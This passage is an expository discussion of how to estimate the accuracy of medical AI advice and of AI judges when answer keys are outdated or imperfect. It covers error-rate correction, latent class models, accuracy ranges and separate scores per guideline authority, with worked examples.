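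Other evaluators have also assumed that error rates carry over. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. On 164 labeled pairs, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%, and the study used these rates to correct results from 65,704 pairs. The larger set included pairs of comments by two human reviewers, but the labeled set did not. The paper calls the assumption that the error rates apply to these human pairs "plausible but untested". In medicine, a judge might be more lenient toward a model that learned the same outdated guideline, and calibrating the judge on another model's answers would not reveal this leniency.

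### A judge that flagged nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check was supposed to flag conversations in which the agent failed. It flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them, such as mishandled order confirmations.

The quantity to correct here is the share of conversations with a defect. A check that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes 0 / 0. If the evaluator instead assumes a sensitivity of about 20%, as another batch suggested, the corrected rate is zero or negative. PPI would give the rate that the human reviewers found in the calibration set, because the check adds no information.

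The cause was partly a software design problem. A model judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations in a larger collection, but the final check did not use the judge's scores or notes. That check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Before correcting a score, an evaluator should therefore make sure the score comes from the judge's verdicts.

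### Correcting the judge leaves the key's errors in place

All of these methods treat the human labels as true. Lee and colleagues state this, and assume that human disagreement either doesn't occur or has been settled by a fixed rule. Choi and colleagues add an extension for imperfect human labels, but their main comparison also treats the benchmark's answers as correct. A corrected score therefore estimates what the human graders would have said. If they used an outdated guideline, the correction reproduces the guideline's errors more precisely.

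In an earlier example, a model that had learned old guidance scored 95.5% against an outdated key, although its true accuracy was 85.5%. Suppose a flawed judge, applying that key, gave it 90%. Perfectly correcting the judge's errors would raise the score to 95.5%, so it would overstate the true accuracy by 10 points instead of 4.5.

An evaluator could try applying the same formula to the key itself. If a four-option key is right on 90% of items and its errors are independent of the model's, the key acts like a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 96.7%. A model that scores 85.7% then gets a corrected score of 95%, which is its true accuracy. But the model with the old guidance gets a corrected score of 106%. The evaluator can at least see that something is wrong, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. When the key's errors and the model's had a correlation of 0.3 in the earlier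 example, a model with 95% accuracy scored 88.9%. The formula corrects that to 98.7%, which is too high but still plausible.

The key error rate alone is therefore not enough. PPI avoids the assumption of independence if the answer key takes the judge's place and newly adjudicated answers take the place of the human labels:

estimated accuracy = score against the key on all items + (score against the new answers − score against the key, both on the re-checked sample).

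For the model with the old guidance, the difference on the sample would be about −10 points, and the estimate would be about 85.5%. For multiple-choice questions, the same re-checked sample works for every model, because the new answers don't depend on any model's output. Each model gets its own correction, which accounts for any errors it shares with the key. For free-text advice, someone would still have to grade each model's answers against the new references.

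### What a calibration set for the key needs

The items re-checked to measure the reference's error rate must be a random sample of the whole benchmark, not only disputed items like those the physicians re-checked in the MedCalc-Bench audit. An evaluator may sample some groups of items more heavily, but must then weight the results to correct for this. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) notes that the dominant correction methods depend on knowing how the sample was drawn.

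The adjudicators should see neither the key nor any model's answer. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) audited 1,000 records from an automated review of scientific papers, and its human reviewer saw only the source material, without the AI's labels or reasons. In Ravikumar's study, however, the form displayed the judge's verdict, and a later attempt to measure the effect of showing it was inconclusive.

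Each item also needs more than one adjudicator. When Zhang and colleagues had two people independently look for defects in 80 conversations, one flagged 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect. Two physicians could each answer from current evidence, with a third to settle disagreements. They should record the date and country for which the answer holds. Items whose answers depend on values, or that have several acceptable answers, should be counted separately.

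A measured error rate depends as much on how errors are defined as on the procedure for finding them. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) reports a hand check of 200 random items from BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, and 34% had a wrong reference answer. Earlier audits of BIRD and a similar benchmark had reported rates from 7% to more than 50%, partly because they defined errors differently. Expert review doesn't guarantee correct reference answers. Of the 68 errors in the sample, 47 remained after BIRD's own team had spent months revising the benchmark.

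How many items would an audit have to cover to measure the key error rate *e* to within two percentage points? For a random sample from a large benchmark, the usual formula with 95% confidence is

*n* = 1.96² × *e*(1 − *e*) / 0.02².

If the rate is around 10%, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 860 items. A smaller benchmark needs fewer because the sample covers a larger share of it. With *N* items in total, the number falls from *n* to about *n* / (1 + *n*/*N*).

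| Key error rate | Items to check, very large benchmark | Items to check, benchmark of 1,273 (the size of MedQA) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 460 | about 340 |
| 10% | about 860 | about 520 |
| 20% | about 1,540 | about 700 |

Clinicians in the earlier MedQA review needed a median of 29 minutes per question. At that pace, two adjudicators who each reviewed 860 items would need about 830 hours in total. The 200 items in the BIRD check give a margin of error of about 6.6 points, which is precise enough to show that an answer key is bad but not to correct a close ranking.

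Stopping early can save work, but the ordinary formula no longer holds if auditors keep checking until they like the result. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) presents a method that remains valid whenever the auditor stops. The method starts with the labels that most affect the score, and it typically needed fewer checks than other methods with the same guarantee. According to the paper, classical guarantees that hold for any error rate can require prohibitively many checks. One such guarantee, which Choi and colleagues use, would require about 4,600 items for a margin of two points.

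The adjudicators' own mistakes matter most when the key has few errors. Suppose they catch 90% of the key's wrong answers but also reject 2% of its right ones. If the key's true error rate is 10%, they will report 10.8%, which is close. If it is 3%, they will report 4.6%, about one and a half times the true rate. A larger sample would not correct this overestimate. The adjudicators' answers will also go out of date. In the Spanish study of guidelines, about 8% of recommendations needed updating within a year, so an adjudicated sample would need re-checking by the following year.

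## Estimating accuracy when no reference is trusted

Correcting a score for known errors requires some answers that the evaluator can trust. Sometimes there are none, because guidelines conflict and no physician's verdict is clearly better than another's. Treating one authority as always right anyway biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. Walter and Irwig, who reviewed the problem in 1988, gave the example of assuming that a senior clinician always makes the right diagnosis.

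Another approach is to combine several imperfect references. In their 2019 review of 209 articles, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe four ways to do this: discrepant resolution, composite reference standards, expert panels and latent class models.

### Composite references and panels

A *composite reference standard* combines several tests by a rule chosen in advance. Suppose two nurses read each patient message, and the message counts as urgent if either nurse flags it. Each nurse catches 80% of the urgent messages and correctly passes 95% of the others, and their errors are independent. Together they catch 96% of the urgent messages but correctly pass only 90% of the others. Among 1,000 messages, 100 of them urgent, this reference would correctly flag 96 and wrongly flag about 88. If the rule required both nurses to flag a message, the reference would wrongly flag only two or three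 messages but miss 36 urgent ones.

The rule determines which kind of error the reference makes. It must also exclude the test under study, because otherwise that test's results would help determine which answers count as correct. An AI benchmark breaks this condition if the model under test helped write the answer key.

An *expert panel* replaces the fixed rule with a joint judgment. Medical AI benchmarks commonly use one. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) presents 3,800 sets of questions and answers annotated by a panel of ten physicians. By the panel's standard, the five models that wrote the answers were between 17.8% and 66.0% accurate.

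In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians judged whether each answer met the criteria, and a further review settled their disagreements. On HealthBench's averaged F1 measure, the physicians agreed with each other at 0.756 and with the final labels at 0.858 and 0.898. Agreement with the final labels is higher partly because most of those labels are verdicts that both physicians had already given. *JHealthBench-L* compared candidate AI graders with the final labels but used 0.756 as the threshold, so a grader could pass and still agree with the final labels less than either physician did.

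Neither method estimates how often the combined reference is wrong. Latent class models are meant to do that without any trusted answers.

### Two tests in two populations

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) describes the classic method for evaluating a new test against a standard test whose error rates are unknown. Both tests are given to everyone in two populations, one with a much higher rate of disease than the other.

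For one population, let *p* be the share of people who have the disease, and let Se₁, Sp₁, Se₂ and Sp₂ be the sensitivities and specificities of the two tests. If the tests err independently, then

share positive on both = *p* × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂).

The first term is the sick people whom both tests catch, and the second is the healthy people whom both tests wrongly flag. Similar equations hold for people who are positive on only one test or on neither.

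Each population gives four counts, but only three can vary freely once the total is known. Three counts are too few to solve for five unknowns, which are the prevalence and the four accuracy figures. A second population adds three more counts but only one more unknown, its own prevalence, if each test is as accurate there as in the first. The equations can then be solved because there are six counts for six unknowns.

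Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. One population came from a school district and the other from a sanatorium.

| | Both positive | Mantoux only | Tine only | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district (555 people) | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium (1,322 people) | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

In the solution, the prevalence is 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. The Mantoux test has a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 99.3%, and the Tine test has a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 98.4%. With these values, the equation for the school district gives 2.5% positive on both tests, or 14 of the 555 people, which matches the observed count.

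The equations have a second solution in which "sick" and "healthy" are swapped. In that solution, the school district has a prevalence of 97.3% and the Mantoux test has a sensitivity of 0.7%. Both solutions fit the counts equally well, so the analyst has to rule one out by assuming that the standard test is better than chance.

The sanatorium researchers had also given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis was proven by culture. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of these patients and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%. This agreement is encouraging but a little surprising, because Hui and Walter thought errors should be independent when two tests work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their example used two skin tests.

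### The same assumptions for medical advice

In an AI evaluation, the two tests could be a model's and a physician's judgments about whether a patient needs to see a doctor the same day. The two populations could be messages to an emergency line, 50% of them urgent, and messages to a clinic's routine inbox, 10% of them urgent.

*The prevalence differs between the two sets.* This is easy to arrange. If the prevalence were the same, the second set would add no information and the equations would have no unique solution.

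*Each source is equally accurate on both sets.* This is doubtful, because urgent messages sent to an emergency line probably describe more obvious emergencies than those sent to the inbox. Suppose the model and the physician each catch 95% of the urgent messages on the emergency line but only 80% of those in the inbox, and both have a specificity of 95% on each set. Hui and Walter's equations then give the model and the physician a sensitivity of 96.5% each, which is higher than the true figure on either set. They also put the share of inbox messages that are urgent at 6.7% instead of 10%.

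Guidelines have the same problem. In the older benchmark that Huang and colleagues examined, most of the liver cancer answers were still current, but more than half of the lung cancer answers were outdated. Using these two topics as the two populations would badly violate the assumption.

The assumption also fails if different physicians answer different questions, because physicians' error rates vary too much to treat them as a single test. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians classified the same 30 patient descriptions by cardiovascular risk. Their agreement with the adjudicated answers, measured by a weighted Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.15 to 0.93.

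*The errors are independent.* This is plausible for slips, such as a typing mistake in the key and a physician's misreading of a message, but not for a guideline and a model trained on it. If those two always gave the same answers, right or wrong, the equations would give both an error rate of zero.

*Both sources must answer the same question.* In *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, Menten and Lesaffre (2015) say an important underlying assumption is that all the tests correspond to the same disease state. A model that answers for an American patient and a guideline written for England do not meet this condition, even if both are right.

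With six counts and six unknowns, no counts are left over to test the assumptions. Three sources that answer one set of yes-or-no questions produce eight possible patterns of answers, which gives seven free counts for seven unknowns and again leaves none over. With four or more sources, there are more counts than unknowns, so an analyst can check whether the pattern of agreement fits the assumptions, although a good fit does not guarantee a correct result.

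### When agreement comes from an old guideline

Suppose 1,000 questions ask whether a patient should receive a certain treatment. Under the old guidance, the answer is yes for 500 of them and no for the other 500. New evidence has since reversed 50 answers in each group. Five sources answer all the questions:

- a guideline that nobody has revised, which gives the old answer every time;
- three AI models that learned the old guidance, each of which gives the old answer on 95% of the questions and slips at random on the rest;
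- one up-to-date physician, who answers every question correctly.

An evaluator who doesn't know which source to trust fits a latent class model that assumes independent errors.

| Source | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old guideline | 90% | 100% |
| Each AI model | 86% | 95% |
| Up-to-date physician | 100% | 90% |

The method reverses the true ranking because it looks for the set of hidden answers that would make the sources' errors independent of each other, and the old answers do this perfectly. If the old answers are treated as correct, each AI model makes only random errors of its own, and the physician appears to make 100 mistakes that no other source shares. When the sources are scored against the correct answers instead, the guideline and the AI models are wrong together on almost the same 100 questions, a pattern that a statistical model with independent errors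 cannot reproduce.

The method would also assign a very high probability to the old, wrong answer when all three AI models repeat it on a reversed question. Even without the guideline, each AI model's answer multiplies the odds in favor of the old answer by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, and the physician's answer divides them by 0.90 / 0.10, or 9. The resulting odds are 19³ / 9, or about 760 to 1, in favor of the wrong answer.

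A larger sample would not help, because the independent model already fits these data exactly. An analyst could instead fit a latent class model in which the guideline and the AI models may share errors. That model could fit equally well if the current answers were taken as correct. The analyst can't tell from the five sources' answers whether the physician is wrong on 100 questions or the other four sources are outdated on them.

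A second up-to-date physician would reveal the problem, since both physicians would depart from the old answers on the same 100 questions. A check of the fit would then show that their answers are linked, but the analyst might interpret this as a shared error. The analyst needs outside information to tell whether the physicians or the old answers are wrong, though a little may be enough. Checking 20 of the 100 disputed questions against recent trials would show which it is.

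### Hearing tests with a known answer

The same failure occurs with real tests. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, worked out how the method gets its estimates when there are three tests with independent errors. Let *m*₁ be the share of people who test positive on the first test, and *p* the estimated prevalence. Let *c*₁₂ be the covariance of the first and second tests, which measures how much more often both are positive than chance would produce. Then

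estimated sensitivity of test 1 = *m*₁ + √[(*c*₁₂ × *c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃) × (1 − *p*) / *p*].

A useless test would have a sensitivity of *m*₁, because it would be positive equally often in sick and healthy people. Agreement with the other two tests raises the estimate above that level, whatever the reason for the agreement.

Pepe and Janes applied the method to three hearing tests given to 666 people whose true hearing status was known. The first test was positive for 51.1% of them. The covariance term is 0.1114 × 0.1038 / 0.0916, or about 0.126, and the estimated prevalence is 53.6%. The first test's estimated sensitivity is therefore 0.511 + √(0.126 × 0.464 / 0.536), or 84.1%, but its true sensitivity was 66.4%.

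| | Sensitivity, estimated | Sensitivity, true | Specificity, estimated | Specificity, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 84.1% | 66.4% | 87.1% | 59.9% |
| Test 2 | 76.2% | 62.5% | 86.7% | 64.0% |
| Test 3 | 89.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 46.3% |

All six estimates were too high, by 14 to 27 percentage points. The estimated prevalence was also too high, since only 42% of the people had impaired hearing. When all three tests were positive, the method gave a 99% probability of impairment, but only 63% of those people were impaired. When all three were negative, it gave less than 1%, but 23% were impaired.

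Nobody could have discovered this from the results of three tests alone. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), the published version of the paper, says the estimators "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

### Models that fit equally well

With more tests, analysts can drop the assumption of independence and let some errors be correlated, but they have to decide how. Pepe and Janes report that in 2004 Paul Albert and Lori Dodd fitted latent class models with different kinds of dependence to the same data and got a wide range of accuracy estimates. *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that with ten or fewer tests it is typically very difficult to tell statistically which kind of dependence is correct. Few evaluations of medical advice could draw on more than ten separate sources.

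*Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* defends the method. It used the method to compare ways of reading a genetic variant and found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. It argues that it is sometimes reasonable to assume that errors are independent, and that the results may hold up even when that assumption is not exactly true. Both arguments are stronger for laboratory methods that read the same gene by different techniques than for AI models trained on similar text.

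A study of *Campylobacter*, a common cause of bacterial food poisoning, shows how analysts can deal with dependence. The usual reference test grows the bacteria from a stool sample, but they are fragile and often die before they can grow. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, compared this culture method with a DNA test and three tests that detect the bacteria's proteins, using samples from 623 patients.

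The study fitted three latent class models. The first assumed independent errors, the second allowed one source of dependence common to all five tests, and the third allowed dependence only among the three protein tests, which work in a similar way. All three closely predicted how many patients had each of the most common combinations of results. For example, 522 patients were negative on every test, and the models predicted between 520 and 522. More detailed checks rejected the first two models but not the third, although it left correlations between two pairs of tests unexplained.

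Culture detected only 82% of infections under the third model, with a margin from 70% to 90%. Two of the protein tests had sensitivities and specificities above 97%. Using culture as the reference would have understated the accuracy of every other test, so the latent class model probably gave more accurate estimates here.

It helped that *Campylobacter* is either present or absent and that the researchers knew from biology which tests were likely to share errors. Evaluations of advice often lack these advantages. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends using knowledge of which tests share errors to specify the dependence in advance. An evaluator could group AI models by developer, but developers rarely disclose which guidelines were in the training data.

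A flexible model can reduce the need to guess how tests depend on each other. In *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) simulated five patterns of dependence and compared two models that allow for it. The *latent trait* model assumes that one hidden characteristic of each patient, such as disease severity, affects all the tests. The *multivariate probit* model gives each pair of tests its own correlation. The probit model performed best overall. The latent trait model did acceptably on data that matched its assumptions, but when correlations varied widely between pairs of tests, it was sometimes worse than assuming independence.

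The result favors the more flexible model, but such models have many unknowns, so their estimates depend partly on what the analyst assumes about the correlations beforehand. In the old-guideline example, the analyst would have to suspect that the four agreeing sources share errors before the model could identify the up-to-date answers.

### Latent class models for AI judges

No published study appears to have used latent class models to estimate the accuracy of medical AI advice. The nearest work, *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026), concerns images and deals with reference labels that depend on who reads the slide and under what conditions. Outside medicine, researchers have applied latent class models to panels of AI models acting as judges.

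Most approaches use a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, which estimates each judge's error rates and the correct labels together. It assumes that the judges err independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested the method on nine judges that share many errors. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority vote of 100 people served as the correct answer. On the main dataset, the judges' majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with the roughly 94% expected if they had erred independently. Across four datasets, the Dawid–Skene method and weighted voting closed at most 11% of this gap, even when the weights were set with help from the correct answers.

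Modeling the dependence between judges can help. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give an example with three judges in which a method that assumes independence assigns near-certainty to the wrong label, even with each judge's exact error rates. They also prove that adding more judges may not fix this. In one of their cases, every judge is better than chance, but most of them give the same wrong answer on a fixed share of items. A method that uses the pattern of agreement can still recover the correct labels, because the judges agree more strongly on one type of item than on the other. On three real tasks with six judges, their method did better than the standard ones. However, it works only if the pattern of agreement differs between the two types of item. It could not distinguish a current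 panel from an outdated one if both were equally unanimous.

The quality of advice may also vary continuously, and *AGORA* (2026) points out that the Dawid–Skene method is misspecified when it does. A management plan, for example, can be anywhere from slightly to badly incomplete, but a method that sorts plans into two hidden groups has to set a cutoff somewhere in that range.

### Asking one judge many times

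A cheaper way to get several ratings is to ask the same judge repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested what this adds. Seven open models judged whether each of 250 answers agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged every answer ten times with each of three prompts, giving 52,500 judgments.

If ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same item, *N* ratings are worth

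*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For gpt-oss-20b, one of the judges, ρ was 0.80 with the standard prompt, so ten ratings were worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.80), or about 1.2. Across all judges and prompts on the 150 easier items, the figure was between 1.07 and 1.81. As *N* grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand ratings from this judge would be worth only about 1.25.

A latent class model that treats the ratings as independent makes a consistent judge look accurate. In all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set, it underestimated the judge's total error rate (the share of correct answers rejected plus the share of incorrect answers accepted), typically by 31 points. Its 95% intervals for the share of incorrect answers accepted never contained the true value.

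Zhang and Martinez propose a *beta-binomial* model instead. It gives each item its own probability of being accepted, so the judge may accept one wrong answer nearly every time and another hardly ever. On the easier items, its intervals for the share of incorrect answers accepted contained the true value in 90% of the combinations. But they were 53 percentage points wide on average, compared with 4 for the independent model. That width reflects how little can be learned from ten ratings by one judge, but it makes the intervals too imprecise to be of much use.

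The method also requires at least five ratings per item and a judge that accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. In seven of the 42 combinations, all on the harder questions and without a reference answer, the judges did not meet the second condition, and the method ranked wrong answers above right ones. A judge that has learned old guidance could cause the same error on questions whose answers have changed, because it would accept the outdated answers and reject the current ones.

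Where the judge was better than chance, human labels for 10% of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 points to 2.7. A random sample would help less, because Zhang and Martinez chose labeled items whose share of correct answers matched that of the whole set. They recommend methods such as prediction-powered inference, which rely on fewer assumptions, when trusted labels are available and the evaluator wants only an overall score.

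### Ranking models without knowing their accuracy

An evaluator may only want to know which model is better, which takes less information than estimating each model's accuracy. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines when a judge's scores can rank models correctly without trusted answers.

A judge that marks answers only as right or wrong can rank models correctly if it is better than chance and makes each kind of error at the same rate for every model. The share of answers it accepts then rises steadily with true accuracy, so the ranking is right even if nobody knows the judge's error rates. If a judge may favor its own answers, the ranking can still be recovered with at least two judges and four models.

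With three or more grades, the same conditions are no longer enough. Suppose a judge gives 0 points for a wrong plan, 1 for a partly right plan and 2 for a fully right one.

| | Judge's grades: wrong / partial / right | Average if the judge marks down 20% of right plans to partial | Average if the judge marks up 20% of wrong plans to partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% / 60% / 20% | 1.05 | 0.95 |
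| Model B | 40% / 20% / 40% | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the first case, the judge graded 20% of model A's plans as right, but those were only 80% of the truly right ones, so 25% were truly right. That leaves 55% partly right and a true average of 1.05. Model B is better if the judge is too strict with right plans, and model A is better if the judge is too lenient with wrong ones. The grades alone don't show which kind of judge it is, and grading more questions would not help. This favors asking judges yes-or-no questions, as HealthBench does, although combining many criteria into one score requires deciding how to weight them.

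In practice, many rankings change little under different assumptions about the judges. Vossler and colleagues varied these assumptions on five benchmarks, and the rankings barely changed on three, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On MMLU-Pro and the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77 and 0.86, respectively, when they allowed judges to treat models very differently.

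They also calculated 95% intervals for each model's rank that include uncertainty about the judges. On GPQA, these intervals contained the true rank for 89% of models, compared with 56% for a standard method that accounts only for the random choice of questions. On Omni-MATH, the figures were 74% and 37%, so even the wider intervals were too narrow.

The condition that the judge treats every model alike is the one most likely to fail for medical advice. It failed in Fiedler's comparison, where the judge ranked the less accurate model higher, and it would also fail if the judge had learned an old guideline.

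### Disputes about values

A latent class model will estimate each source's accuracy even when there is no correct answer to measure it against. Suppose an analyst collects yes-or-no advice about mammograms for women in their 40s from twenty guideline bodies and physicians, and fits a model with two classes. The model will assign each woman to "should be screened" or "should not" and give every source a sensitivity and a specificity. But part of the disagreement is about how many false alarms are acceptable for each prevented death. A source with a low "sensitivity" may just give more weight to the harms.

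Diagnostic researchers have raised a milder form of this objection. Pepe and Janes argue that if a disease has no clinical definition, the accuracy of a test for it is not well defined either. Asselineau and colleagues warn that the statistical classes may correspond to a related but different condition, and consider the method meaningful only when the disease is unambiguously defined. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is a harder case than *Campylobacter*. *Toward an operative diagnosis in sepsis* describes it as a condition without a real gold standard, but uses a latent class approach anyway. It defends this by comparison with the social sciences, which have long studied things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and trust.

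This defense works better if the classes are not supposed to be correct answers. According to the documentation of the *randomLCA* package, which fits these models, latent class models were originally developed for sociology, to identify subgroups of people. An analyst could return to that use by having the model sort physicians by their answers to several questions, instead of sorting patients by the answers of several physicians.

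Suppose 500 physicians answer ten questions about when to screen for cancer. A statistical model might find that about 300 favor early screening on most questions, while the other 200 usually prefer to wait or leave the decision to the patient. An evaluator could then report that an AI model's advice matches the first group on nine questions and the second on three. Neither figure would measure accuracy, and the first group's larger size would not make its answers correct.

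The groups would still depend on the analyst's choices, such as how many groups to look for, and the analysis would divide physicians into groups even if their views varied gradually. Members of a group may also agree because their training taught them the same outdated facts, rather than because they share the same values. To distinguish these explanations, a survey could ask physicians to estimate the benefits and harms as well as give their recommendations.

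## Reporting scores without assuming one correct answer

Latent class models replace a trusted reference with assumptions about how the sources err, and evaluators usually can't check those assumptions. Evaluators can avoid making them by claiming less, for example by reporting a range of possible accuracies, a separate score for each authority, or a rate of agreement. They can also accept several answers to one question, or track patient outcomes instead of using an answer key.

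### A range for the true accuracy

Suppose an audit of a random sample shows that an answer key is wrong on a share *e* of its items, but nobody knows how a model behaves on those items. If the model's measured score is *M*, its true accuracy lies between *M* − *e* and *M* + *e*. The proof takes two lines:

1. As in the earlier equation for shared errors, the measured score and the true accuracy can differ only on the share *e* where the key is wrong.
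2. The difference is greatest if the model repeats all of the key's errors, which makes its true accuracy *M* − *e*, or answers all of those items correctly, which makes it *M* + *e*.

A model that scores 92% against a key with an error rate of 8% therefore has a true accuracy between 84% and 100%.

When *M* + *e* is more than 100%, the upper limit on true accuracy is 200% − *M* − *e*, which is below 100%. The earlier model with the old guidance scored 95.5% against a key that was wrong on 10% of items, so at least 5.5% of its answers repeated the key's errors and its true accuracy could be at most 94.5%. The range for this model is 85.5% to 94.5%, and its true accuracy was 85.5%, the bottom of that range.

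The range is narrow enough to be useful only if few of the key's answers are wrong. Physicians unanimously judged that about 2.9% of MedQA's answers were probably wrong. If the key's error rate is 2.9%, Med-Gemini's score of 91.1% means its true accuracy is between 88.2% and 94.0%. In the random sample from BIRD, the database benchmark, 34% of the reference answers were wrong. At that rate, a score of 80% would be compatible with any accuracy from 46% to 86%. The error rate *e* is also an estimate, so a cautious evaluator would calculate the range for every plausible value.

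### Ranges in diagnostic research

Economists call this approach *partial identification*, because the data narrow a quantity to a range without determining its exact value. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives the narrowest possible ranges for a test's sensitivity and specificity when the reference's error rates are known. In one example, the reference has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the new test agrees with it on 90% of people, half of them positive on both tests. The new test's sensitivity and specificity can then be anywhere from 80% to 100%, which matches the simple formula above. The new test may therefore be better than its reference, which a study that treats the reference as perfect cannot show.

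An assumption about shared errors can narrow the range. Obradović considers tests with a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference is wrong, the new test is at least as likely to repeat the error as to avoid it. If this holds for people with and without the disease, the upper limit in the example falls from 100% to 90%. Similarly, a model that repeats at least half of the errors in a benchmark's answer key can't be more accurate than its score. An evaluator would need evidence for that assumption, since GPT-5 chose the outdated answer on only 15% of the questions in the experiment with successive guideline editions.

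Obradović also applied the method to BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test. In the study behind its emergency authorization in the United States, BinaxNOW missed 15.4% of the infections that a laboratory PCR test found. Obradović assumed, based on earlier research, that PCR gives no false positives but misses 10% of infections. Out of 100 infected people, PCR would then find 90, and BinaxNOW would catch about 76 of those. It could have caught at most about four of the other ten, because few people tested positive on BinaxNOW alone. BinaxNOW therefore missed between 20% and 24% of infections, so the published 15.4% was too low. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had required an estimated sensitivity of at least 80%, and BinaxNOW's true sensitivity may have been lower.

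### The gap between two models

Score ranges for individual models often overlap even when the ranking is secure. If two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question, both are right or both are wrong, so the question can't affect the gap between them. If they give different answers and the key is right, both scores are correct. Therefore, only questions where the key is wrong and the models disagree can make the measured gap misleading.

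On a 100-item test, each item with a wrong answer in the key can shift the gap between two models by up to two points. If model A repeats the key's error and model B answers correctly, A gains a one-point lead on that item when it should trail by one. Suppose A scores 92%, B scores 89%, and 1% of the answers in the key are wrong. A's true lead is then between one and five points. If 8% were wrong, each model's true score could fall anywhere in a 16-point range.

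An evaluator can find the true gap between two models' scores by re-checking only the items on which their answers differ. Suppose models A and B differ on 60 of 1,000 items. A alone matches the answer key on 42, B alone matches it on 12, and neither does on six. Reviewers find that the key is wrong on 20 of the 42 and that B answered those correctly, but they confirm the key on the other 40 items. A is right on 22 items and B on 32, so B is ahead by one percentage point.

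This procedure resembles discrepant resolution but avoids the bias, because the skipped items can't change the gap. It doesn't show how accurate either model is, and the number of items to check grows with each additional model. It also works poorly for free-text advice, since two written plans are rarely identical.

Ranges still assume that every question has a correct answer, so they don't help when authorities disagree because of their values.

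### One score for each authority

An evaluator can instead score the same answers against each authority's guidance. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

- On 70 questions, all the guidelines agree and have not changed. The model gets 66 right.
- On 20 questions, American and European guidance differ. The model's answer matches the American guidance on 18 and the European on two.
- On 10 questions, the American and European bodies have both made the same revision to their advice. The model gives the new answer on six and the old answer on four.

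The score depends on which answer key the evaluator uses.

| | Old edition | New edition |
|---|---|---|
| American guidance | 66 + 18 + 4 = **88%** | 66 + 18 + 6 = **90%** |
| European guidance | 66 + 2 + 4 = **72%** | 66 + 2 + 6 = **74%** |

The same answers score 88% under the old American key and 74% under the new European one. Most of the difference comes from the 20 questions where the two sides disagree.

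Reporting the three groups separately is more informative than any of the four totals. The model is right on 94% of the undisputed questions, follows American guidance on 90% of the disputed ones, and gives current advice on 60% of the revised ones. Another model could also score 88% under the old American key but need different fixes. It might answer all 70 undisputed questions correctly, split the disputed ones evenly, and give the old answer on eight of the ten revised ones.

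If the questions don't say where the patient lives, scores on the disputed group mainly show which country the model assumes. To test whether the model can adapt to the patient's country, an evaluator has to ask each question once for each country, as Bergamaschi and colleagues did with their paired American and international criteria. A model that adapted perfectly would score 100% on both versions.

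Reporting separate scores takes more work and more questions. Two authorities with two editions each require four answer keys, and someone has to keep them current. Each score also rests on fewer questions, which makes it less certain. The 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97% for 18 matches out of 20, and from about 31% to 83% for six out of ten. A company could also advertise only the higher score, 90%.

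The evaluator also has to decide which authorities to include. During the vaccine dispute of 2026, an evaluator would have needed at least three answer keys for the United States alone. The report should also describe the evidence behind each body's position, because giving each one its own column doesn't mean their advice is equally well supported.

### Agreement instead of accuracy

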